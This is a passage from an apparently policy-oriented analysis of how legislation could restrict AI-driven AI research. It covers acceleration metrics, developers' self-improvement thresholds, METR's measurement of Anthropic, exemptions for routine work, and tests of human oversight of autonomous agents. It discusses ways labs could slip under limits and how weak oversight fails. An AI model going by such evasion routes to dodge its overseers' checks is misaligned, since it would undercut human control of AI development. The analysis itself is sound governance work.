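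OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) recommends basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Perplexity can still show improvement after models answer every question on an exam correctly.

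Perplexity has other faults. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model that learns to check its working may solve twice as many mathematics problems yet predict a newspaper article no better than before. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A law could require a common test text and an independent body to run the test, but perplexity would still miss much of the improvement from post-training.

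Compute saved is a better unit for a single contribution. The developer trains one small model with the old recipe and another with the new one, then compares how many operations each needs to reach the same score. If the old recipe needs $10^{22}$ operations and the new one $8 \times 10^{21}$, the saving is 20%. An inspector could repeat the longer run in about a day and a half on two hundred leading chips of 2023. This works for a data filter or a new architecture, but less well for new abilities, because the old recipe may never reach the new score, however much compute it uses. Savings on small models also do not always hold at full size. The law should fix the test sizes in advance, because a developer could otherwise choose the size that showed the smallest saving.

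Research time saved is closer to what legislators fear, but people estimate it poorly. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold speed-up from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold rise in the value of their work. With a legal threshold of 2.5, the same people would be over the limit if the regulator asked about speed and under it if the regulator asked about value. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers even believed that AI had sped them up when they had worked 19% more slowly with it, according to Bowley's *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

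Congress could also leave "material" undefined and let a regulator apply it. Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Accountants often used 5% as a rule of thumb, but in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission told them not to rely on a percentage alone and to consider small misstatements both individually and together. An AI regulator with similar freedom could act on a contribution that barely raises any benchmark score but removes the last human step from a training loop. However, courts have no experience applying such a standard to successor systems, despite their decades of securities cases. Companies would not know in advance which experiments were lawful, and defendants facing criminal penalties would probably challenge the standard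 as unconstitutionally vague.

A sensible draft law would set a threshold for compute saved and let the regulator, after public notice, add contributions that the threshold misses. Benchmarks could then show how much the whole system has improved. Estimates of time saved are worth collecting, but they are too easy to distort to be the basis for a penalty.

### From faster tasks to faster research

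AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others, so a large gain on one task may do little for the whole. Let $p$ be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it took before AI, and let $s$ be how many times faster that share now goes. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up half of a 100-day project, an agent that codes ten times faster cuts those 50 days to 5. The project then takes 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If coding takes up 80 of the 100 days, the project shrinks to 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even with an infinitely fast agent, the speed-up would be only 2 times in the first case and 5 times in the second.

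The remaining, slower work includes deciding what to try and waiting for chips to finish their computations. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk about how quickly research might accelerate, lists expensive experiments and the need to retrain models from scratch as possible bottlenecks, but treats none of them as decisive.

A law that used the formula would have to specify when to measure $p$. In the project with 80 days of coding, coding takes up only 8 of 28 days, or 29%, once the agent is in use. A company could accurately record how its staff spend their time, enter 29% instead of 80%, and report a speed-up of about 1.35 when the true figure was 3.6.

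Speed-ups on Anthropic's training-code test rose from about threefold to 52-fold in eleven months, a result that a legislator could easily misread. If the same speed-ups applied to a tenth of all the work in a laboratory, which is a generous assumption, research overall would be 1.07 times as fast with the threefold speed-up and 1.11 times as fast with the 52-fold one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. If the formula applied exactly, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would produce 1.3 times as many releases if coding made up about 36% of the work. The flat downloads suggest that many of the extra releases mattered little to users. Under a statute that counted code or completed tasks, both cases would qualify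 as material advances, whether or not anyone had built a much better system.

By the same arithmetic, automating the last small share of the work can cause a dangerous jump in overall speed. If AI does nine-tenths of the work 52 times faster, the overall speed-up is about 8.5, because people still do the last tenth at their old pace. If AI then takes over that tenth, also doing it 52 times faster, the overall speed-up rises to 52. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to which jobs people still do than to how fast AI does the others.

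The formula also assumes that people keep the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become quicker to do. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to account for this, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). A commenter on Kwa's note calculated that code output could at most have doubled if other work had taken half of the contributors' time and nothing could replace it. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that staff use code in place of other effort now that it is quicker to produce, for instance by trying an idea they would once have argued about.

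All the economic models Kwa used implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but this rests on the large assumption that new code was as good and as concise as old code. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Another comment on Kwa's note describes a workplace where easier coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

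### Small gains that multiply

Any limit on a single contribution leaves smaller contributions free. Suppose the law restricts AI contributions that improve training efficiency by 5% or more, and a laboratory's agents find eighteen improvements of 4% each. No single improvement is material. If the gains are independent, their combined effect is

$$1.04^{18} \approx 2.03$$

so the laboratory can train the same model with half the compute, and the law has restricted nothing. This can happen without any plan to evade the law, because agents that run hundreds of experiments will tend to find many small gains.

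With a rolling total, the law would multiply all gains from the past twelve months and restrict further work once the product passed, say, 1.25. Five gains of 4% come to 1.22, and a sixth brings the total to 1.27. The developer would have to measure every gain, including many too small to distinguish from noise. Multiplying also overstates the total when gains overlap. If two filters remove the same bad pages, for example, the second adds nothing. And because gains older than twelve months no longer count, a laboratory could make five 4% gains a year indefinitely, doubling its efficiency about every three and a half years. Legislators might accept that pace, but they should choose it deliberately.

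Counting by project is easier, because laboratories already organise budgets and code by project. However, the laboratory also decides what counts as a project, so it could stay under the limit by treating eighteen teams, each with one improvement, as separate projects. To prevent this, the law could define a project as everything that goes into one successor system. It would then need a rule for improvements that go into several systems, such as a better training library, because a developer would otherwise assign them to whichever project was furthest below the limit.

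If laboratories only had to report small gains, they could continue the work until the regulator noticed a pattern. If the duty applied to gains of 1% or more, a large laboratory might file hundreds of reports a year, and the regulator would need engineers to read them. The reports would also be worth stealing, because a list of every change that worked would give a competitor most of what it needed to make the same gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has defended the company's secrecy on similar grounds, saying that revealing what drives its speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

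A better solution is to measure the combined gain directly. The developer would keep a frozen copy of its training recipe from the day the law took effect, and every few months an inspector would run both it and the current recipe and compare the results. This would capture all eighteen gains and account for overlaps between them, without the developer having to send a list of its secrets off site. If the gains arrived evenly over a year, a test after six months would show an improvement of about 42%. The comparison could not separate gains found by AI from those found by people, so the developer would also need to record who or what produced each change and show inspectors the records on site.

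### The developers' own thresholds

Three large developers have already tried to define a dangerous degree of acceleration in their voluntary safety policies. The most precise definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold can also be crossed through "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must see or expect AI capabilities advancing at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at twice the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, substantially explains the doubling.

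Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test if AI speeds up only the algorithms, because it then has to triple their pace. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

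Anthropic's first wording, from February 2026, was less clear. It referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). A legislature could take years to correct a similar ambiguity, and in the meantime a company could argue for whichever reading suited it.

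The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

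The pace test for Critical has a clear number, but OpenAI can apply it only after several months of the acceleration it is meant to guard against. The alternative test could be met sooner, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman research scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection and adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework by August 2026, so the levels may change. A statute should copy out in full any definition it borrows, because if it only referred to a company's policy, the company could change the law by changing the policy.

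The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has caused AI progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Threshold | What must advance | Compared with | Cause | Amount |
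|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI capabilities overall | Expected rate, and fastest sustained rate, without significant AI contributions | Plausibly and substantially automated research | Double the rate |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers' capacity | 2024 | The model | A mid-career engineer for every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical (pace test) | Generations of models | 2024 | The model | Five times as fast, for several months |
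| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress | Historical rates | Use of the model | "Substantially" |

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside measurement relevant to these thresholds. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

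METR's broader conclusion was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow.

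A 1.9-fold pace is almost exactly at Anthropic's limit, well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, and probably enough to meet Google DeepMind's standard of "substantially". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already passed its own limit. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the exact amount was hard to determine. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

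Anthropic had handled the same uncertainty less openly in August. In its public report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

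A law with a limit of exactly 2 would give every company an incentive to report 1.97 as "less than 2". The law could weaken that incentive by basing duties on the range of plausible values. Monitoring could tighten once 2 fell inside the 95% interval, as it does in METR's estimate, and a pause could begin once the central estimate passed 2. The regulator would also need the unredacted data. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to take much of the result on trust. The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. When METR added them, the estimate rose to about 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card for Haiku 5.5.

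Anthropic's test is the best model for a statute because it specifies all four things that "materially advance" leaves undefined. But it measures a whole company over a long period, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether next week's experiment is lawful. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or easier thresholds might be sensible. A law could apply a training-efficiency limit to individual contributions and use Anthropic's test to decide when to tighten it.

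Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a rule that would not depend on measuring individual contributions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

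The length of the wait matters a great deal. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. With a 90-day wait, staff could have started using the July model for research in October, when its two successors were finished or nearly finished. With a 14-day wait, they could have used each model within weeks of its completion. An inspector could check compliance from access logs much more easily than they could measure acceleration. The rule would still need a test for which new models are powerful enough to require a wait, and it would not restrict the use of older models in the meantime.

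### Losing the comparison without AI

All of these tests depend on an estimate of how fast research would go without AI, which is becoming harder to make. METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial with newer tools but could not complete the repeat. Bowley explains that many developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they refused to join a control group that worked without it. Such a trial could also understate how useful AI is if the people who agree to work without it are those who gain least from it, or if they offer only tasks on which it helps little.

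Even if a laboratory found willing volunteers, its code, tools and schedules would by then be built around every researcher having agents, and some staff would never have worked without them. Taking the agents away for a month would show how badly people cope with losing them, not how fast a laboratory designed for human researchers would move. The result would probably make AI look more useful than it is, so the measurement errors would not all be in the same direction.

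Records of a laboratory's past pace are useful only for a while, because they reflect the staff, chips and unsolved problems of the time, and the easy improvements available in 2024, for example, have already been made. Staff surveys are a weak substitute. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they were unaided, while the company's measured progress had only about doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

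A law could preserve a usable comparison, but the trials would have to start before any pause, while developers still have older models running and some staff who remember how to work without AI. Covered developers could assign a small random sample of projects to people working without AI, and pay them for the inconvenience. Where that is no longer practical, they could randomly assign projects to use either the current model or one from a year earlier. Researchers would object much less to using an older model than to using none, and the result would show how much a year of model progress had added. Linking several such comparisons would give a longer record, but errors would build up. If each annual figure were uncertain by 20%, the total over three years would be uncertain by about 35%.

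## Separating routine support from restricted development

A law that required inspectors to test every AI contribution for a material advance would soon overwhelm them. At OpenAI's reported ratio of agent work to human work, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would produce about 3,100 agent-workdays of output for inspectors to check each day, and much of it would be repaired scripts, renamed files and charts. The law therefore needs to exempt routine support, meaning AI help with ordinary work.

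The category also protects people whom legislators did not mean to restrict. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that relied on a fixed compute threshold, warned that it could capture "routine, nonfrontier AI development" while missing smaller, more efficient models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). People who break the bans in Sanders and Casar's bill could face up to 20 years in prison, and the summary of the bill lists no exemption for ordinary work. It is unclear from the summary whether the bans would cover an engineer who asks an agent to fix a typo in a training script.

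### Four meanings of "routine"

People call work routine when it is frequent, takes little skill, has little effect, or is customary in their trade. A single task can be routine in some of these senses but not others. Suppose a laboratory collects new web pages every week, and an agent runs a standard script that deletes one of any two pages sharing more than 80% of their phrases. One week the agent lowers the threshold to 70%. The work is routine in the first two senses, because the laboratory does it often and a new employee could change the number. But nobody knows the effect of the change until someone trains a model on the remaining pages. It may do nothing, or it may remove enough repetition that the next model reaches the same score with 6% less compute.

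Custom is the most dangerous of the four because it changes as laboratories automate more work. At Anthropic, an exemption for work that laboratories "customarily" give to AI would have grown from covering very little to covering most programming between early 2025 and May 2026, without any legislator voting on it. A company that wanted to exempt a new task would only have to automate it and wait for its competitors to do the same. Fixing the custom as of a certain date would stop the exemption from growing, but it would reward whichever laboratories had automated most by then. It is better to leave custom out of the definition.

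The law is meant to control effect, which is the hardest of the four to predict. Frequency and skill are easier to observe, but the web-page example shows that they are poor guides to effect.

### How existing laws draw the line

Section 41 of the US tax code gives companies a credit for research, so it has to separate research from ordinary business. It excludes "routine data collection" and "routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control", along with efficiency surveys and market research, according to Swanson Reed's *Routine Data Collection*. A law pausing AI development should not copy the first exclusion, because laboratories collect training data every day and the choice of data can determine how good the successor system is.

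Under a more useful rule in the accompanying regulation, using computers to process information "does not itself establish that qualified research has been undertaken", according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A moratorium could similarly provide that a task is not restricted development merely because an AI agent is involved.

Officials and companies have fought over how new the knowledge must be to qualify for the credit. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed rules in December 1998 and issued final ones on 3 January 2001. The final rules required a company to seek information that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals". Companies objected, and before the end of the month the IRS published a notice responding to their concerns. The replacement rules, which took effect on 2 January 2004 according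 to the IRS, dropped the requirement, so a company can now claim the credit for working out something that its competitors already know.

That lower bar suits a moratorium better. If a laboratory's agent rediscovers a training method that a rival keeps secret, the method isn't new to the field, but the laboratory still gets a stronger model. The final rules also came five years after the first proposal, which suggests that a regulator may not settle the meaning of a vague word quickly.

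Companies want their work to count as research when they claim a tax credit, but they would want it to count as routine under a moratorium. If a laboratory has claimed the research credit for a project, the law could therefore presume that the project is not routine support. The law would have to let the laboratory rebut this presumption, because the credit covers plenty of harmless work. US law keeps tax returns confidential, so the moratorium would have to require laboratories to hand over the relevant claims themselves.

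The most detailed rules come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. National statisticians use the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) to decide what counts as research and development. An activity has to meet five criteria:

- It aims at new findings (novel).
- It rests on original ideas that are not obvious (creative).
- Nobody can be sure at the start of the result, or of the time and money it will take (uncertain).
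- Someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records (systematic).
- Others could reproduce or use the results (transferable or reproducible).

The manual then applies these criteria to borderline cases. A routine blood test is not research, but a special programme of tests on patients taking a new drug is. Adjusting a factory's welding machines for maximum speed is not research either. Troubleshooting usually does not count, although solving a problem it uncovers may. The manual also excludes routine software debugging unless it happens before experimental development ends. This debugging rule would suit a law pausing AI development, because the same bug fix can matter far more in an unfinished training system than in a billing page.

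Two of the criteria would create gaps in a moratorium. A business's findings count as novel only if its industry does not already use them, so copying a rival's method would be exempt. The manual also excludes routine changes from creative work on the ground that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D". A statute that borrowed this idea would treat a discovery as routine, rather than as research, if an AI agent made it without human help, and so would exempt the most automated work from a law written to restrict automation.

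In its draft supplement *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), the OECD warns that automation can make the steps of machine-learning development routine, which calls into question whether they still count as research. That is acceptable in statistics but not in regulation, because a law that used the same test would stop covering each task just as AI took it over.

The supplement also has a rule for ordinary work inside a research project. The cost of routine software that records data from a laboratory instrument counts as research if the project needs the software. The OECD suggests testing this by asking whether the project would be viable without it. In AI development, this test would cover nearly everything, since a training run also needs working passwords and enough disk space. Australia's tax incentive offers a better model because it separates "core" from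 "supporting" research. A moratorium could restrict core work and only require records of supporting work.

Some companies say that routine work cannot be separated from development. According to the OECD, Amazon declined to report research spending separately to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that it researches, builds and maintains products at the same time and that "any dividing line" would be imprecise. AI laboratories could make the same argument with more justification, because one agent may repair a training script and redesign it in a single session. A default rule would answer this argument by counting all of a developer's work as restricted if its records do not separate the two kinds.

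US export rules identify development by its stage, without using the word "routine". The arms-export regulation, in the eCFR's *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*, relates development to "all stages prior to serial production", including design, prototype testing and pilot production. Whether a task counts as development therefore depends on when serial production begins, not on how inventive the task is.

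However, AI models have no obvious equivalent of serial production. Copying a finished model takes minutes, and laboratories keep training models after release. If release marked the end of development, the restriction would cover every typo fix made before release but not Sol's rewriting of the kernels that serve released models. According to PolicyRisk, the tax credit has the same weakness because it excludes research after commercial production.

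The Treasury partly closed this gap when it adapted the definition for its 2024 rules on American investment in sensitive foreign technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Develop* (2024) includes "design or substantive modification" among the stages. This wording suits upgrades to existing models, but someone must decide which modifications are substantive.

Copying export law's exception for fundamental research would be risky. Universities can treat development technology and source code from such research as free of export controls, according to Stanford's *Export Controlled Development Technology*. But a training method that an agent discovers at a university would help a laboratory build more capable AI just as much as one discovered in-house, and publication would make it available to every laboratory.

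### AlphaEvolve's 1%

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve code. One of its first results was a faster kernel for training Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. This could count as either ordinary tuning or a small piece of self-improvement, depending on the rule applied.

The kernel multiplies large grids of numbers called matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns takes up about 134 megabytes at two bytes per number, and multiplying two of them produces a third. A chip's fastest memory usually cannot hold all three, so the kernel works through them in smaller pieces called tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip wastes time fetching data, and if they are too large, they do not fit. The best tiles depend on the shape of the matrices and the design of the chip. Google's experts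 had written a rule for choosing tiles, and AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better one.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve searches for better code. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes to the code. The system compiles each new version, runs the evaluator on it, and stores the best correct versions in a database that supplies the starting points for the next round. It also keeps some variety in the database so the search does not settle too early on one approach.

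According to Google DeepMind (2025), the new method sped up the kernel by 23% and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Alexander Novikov, a researcher there, confirmed in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the 1% was an end-to-end saving. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of training time. Let $p$ be that share. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs only $1/1.23$ of its old time, so

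$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.053$$

If Google meant instead that the kernel took 23% less time, the share would be about 4.3%. Either share is plausible for one kernel among many. Both of Google's figures are self-reported, and an outsider would need the training logs to confirm them.

A 1% saving on a 90-day training run is a little under 22 hours. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, developers gain 1% about every three days. Even an infinitely fast version of the kernel would have saved only about 5%. The improvement was therefore well below any threshold a legislature would likely set for a single contribution.

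Such work has since become common. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that an agent at Meta sped up production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and cut kernel development time from weeks to hours. The closest parallel to Google's case is in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers post-training of DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend chips. Before an agent began revising the code, a solver cut a common matrix-multiplication kernel's running time by 6.55% just by choosing better tiles.

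The gains can vary by matrix shape. *CAKE* (2026) reports a kernel that averaged 1.27 times the reference speed over four matrix shapes but ran 6% slower than the reference on one of them. After a follow-up search, the kernel ran 2% faster than the reference on that shape, and the average rose to 1.33 times the reference speed. An inspector who looked only at the first average would have missed the slow case, and a company that wanted to understate the gain could have reported only that case.

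Outsiders can now use these methods too. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to its customers, and *CompoundingKernel* (2026), another paper on self-improving kernel generation, cites at least eight systems from 2025 and 2026 that write kernels or evolve code. Under a test based on customary practice, producing AlphaEvolve's kernel would have counted as restricted development when Google announced it and as routine support about a year later, although the work was the same.

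The other tests also give conflicting results. Choosing tile sizes resembles adjusting a welding machine, which the OECD's manual does not count as research. But the manual does count more efficient algorithms based on new techniques, and AlphaEvolve's rule is arguably one. Britain's tax authority asks whether a competent professional could readily have deduced the solution. Google's experts had not found it, so the kernel probably counts as research. But a competent professional with access to AlphaEvolve might find it in an afternoon, so a statute that used this test would have to specify a professional working without AI. Under the export definition, the kernel is plainly development, because it helped to train models that Google had not yet released.

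It makes most sense for a moratorium to treat Google's kernel as development. Maintenance restores a system to what it did before, whereas development makes the system more capable or lets it do the same work with fewer resources. Maintenance can save more time in the short run. Claude's repair of Anthropic's crashing training jobs spared an engineer two or three days of work, while the kernel would save 22 hours on a 90-day run. But the repair only returned Anthropic to where it had been the week before, whereas the kernel shortens every later training run that uses it. Such lasting gains can compound, so lawmakers should be more concerned with them.

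### Three ways to draft the exemption

A closed list names the tasks that AI may do. It might include restoring crashed jobs, updating software libraries, converting file formats and running payroll. Separate exemptions would cover testing and documentation. Engineers and small companies benefit most because they can follow the list without hiring a lawyer. Inspectors also benefit because they can check an agent's logs against it.

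But a list of permitted tasks goes out of date. A harmless new kind of task stays forbidden until someone amends the list, and a listed task can come to include work it wasn't meant to cover. "Performance tuning" might once have meant an engineer trying a few settings. If an agent doubled the speed of kernels that take up half of a training run's time, the run would take 25% less time, and the laboratory could still call it performance tuning. Companies would have good reason to lobby for entries this loose.

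A general standard would instead exempt any work that is "routine and does not materially advance a successor system". A regulator could apply it to tasks that nobody had imagined when the law passed. But it would favor the largest laboratories, which can pay for legal opinions and negotiate with the regulator over hard cases, while a start-up would have to guess. Hindsight would also be a serious problem where prison is a possible penalty, because a change that looked trivial when it was made might look like an obvious breakthrough to judges and regulators after the next model had done well.

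The third method, a list with an override, exempts listed tasks unless their effect exceeds a set limit. This lets the drafter include more tasks. Kernel tuning could be on the list, and with a limit of 5%, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving would remain exempt while a 25% saving would not. Engineers would keep most of the certainty of a closed list, and the public would have some protection against tasks whose effects become larger than their names suggest. The limit would also have to apply to the combined effect of listed tasks. There is a precedent in the OECD's rules on systems software, under which projects that are not research individually may become research when they form part of a larger project.

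The override's main weakness is that engineers starting a search for a better kernel don't know whether it will save 1% or 25%, so a law that punished the search would punish them for succeeding. The restriction should apply when the laboratory uses the result. Agents could search freely within the listed tasks, but a laboratory that measured a gain above the limit would need permission before using the change to train a successor.

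For kernels, this would take almost no extra work, because the evaluator already measures the speed of every version. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the agent cannot edit the accuracy test that its kernels must pass, and an inspector could require the same protection for the speed test. The effect of a data filter is harder to measure, so the law should require a small-model comparison for any listed task that changes training data. Large laboratories already run such comparisons, but a small company might find them expensive, so the law could exempt developers below a certain size.

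Requiring permission for a search would not fully control how its results are used. Once an agent has found a much better way to divide a matrix, an engineer can learn the idea from the agent's code and write a new version by hand in an afternoon. The laboratory could then claim that a person made the improvement.

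## Deciding how much human involvement is enough

If a law restricted only autonomous development, a laboratory could defend itself by showing that a person took part. Several proposals come close to this. Khanna's planned bill would ban AI that improves itself and modifies its objectives "without human input", as Common Dreams puts it. The monitoring bill would let federal evaluators ask how much work a developer completes "without human review", according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Input, review, approval and assistance are different kinds of involvement. For example, a researcher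 who types one sentence and does nothing more has supplied input but has not reviewed anything.

### Four tests of autonomy

A law could test whether a person set the goal, approved each step, reviewed the result, or could have stopped the work. Sol's post-training of Luna would probably fail the test for approval of each step, because Sol carried out the steps itself. A researcher set the goal by writing the prompt, OpenAI presumably checked Luna before releasing it, and its staff could have cancelled the job, so the other three tests would allow Sol's work.

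The goal test is easy to satisfy because nearly every chain of agents starts with an instruction from someone. "Make the next model better at mathematics" is a goal that agents could work on for a year. Bodkin and colleagues cite a ladder of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. On its fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny puts Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". If a broad intention counts as a goal, even work on the fourth step passes the test. A drafter using this test should require the person to specify the change, for instance to lower the threshold for duplicate web pages to 70% and compare the scores.

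Requiring a person to approve each step would be too demanding if every decision counted as a step. Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Approving them at five seconds each would take about 1.4 million hours, a month's work for more than 8,000 people. The law would have to define a step as something larger, such as adding a dataset or launching a training run.

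Nearly all work would pass a test of whether someone could have stopped it, because a laboratory can shut off its own chips. But being able to stop an agent is little help to people who don't know what it is doing, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack shows. Whether someone reviewed the result is the most practical of the four tests, although a laboratory can formally pass it with very little reviewing.

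### What a ban on autonomous work would cover

According to IANS, Khanna said of the technology he wants to ban, "It's actually something we don't have the capability to do right now." Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, supports him. The index uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI split frontier research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI adds nothing, and at level 1 it is occasionally convenient. At level 2 it speeds up parts of a task, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At level 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At level 4 it "leads" and completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. At level 5 it works autonomously,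 with "little or no human involvement".

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the measured work reached level 5. The table applies the four tests to each level.

| A person must have | Level 3 (at least 64% of the work) | Level 4 (26%) | Level 5 (none) |
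|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if a broad instruction counts |
| Approved each step | Exempt only if a step can be large | Restricted | Restricted |
| Reviewed the result | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted |
| Been able to stop it | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt while staff control the chips |

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models make the ratings. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The records may also be incomplete, since an agent could finish a dull job without anyone mentioning it on Slack. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective". Such ratings are useful for tracking a trend but not reliable enough to decide whether someone has committed a crime.

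Even so, the gap between the levels is large enough to matter. A ban that started at level 4 would have covered about a quarter of the work Anthropic measured in August, while a ban on level 5 work would have covered none of it. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat. AI can therefore speed up progress a great deal even when a ban on autonomous development would restrict nothing.

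A drafter who still prefers a ban at level 5 should at least copy Epoch AI's phrase "little or no" when describing human involvement. Mint describes the same level as work without a human in the loop, and a laboratory could escape a ban worded that way by adding one person to press an approval button.

### Approval without review

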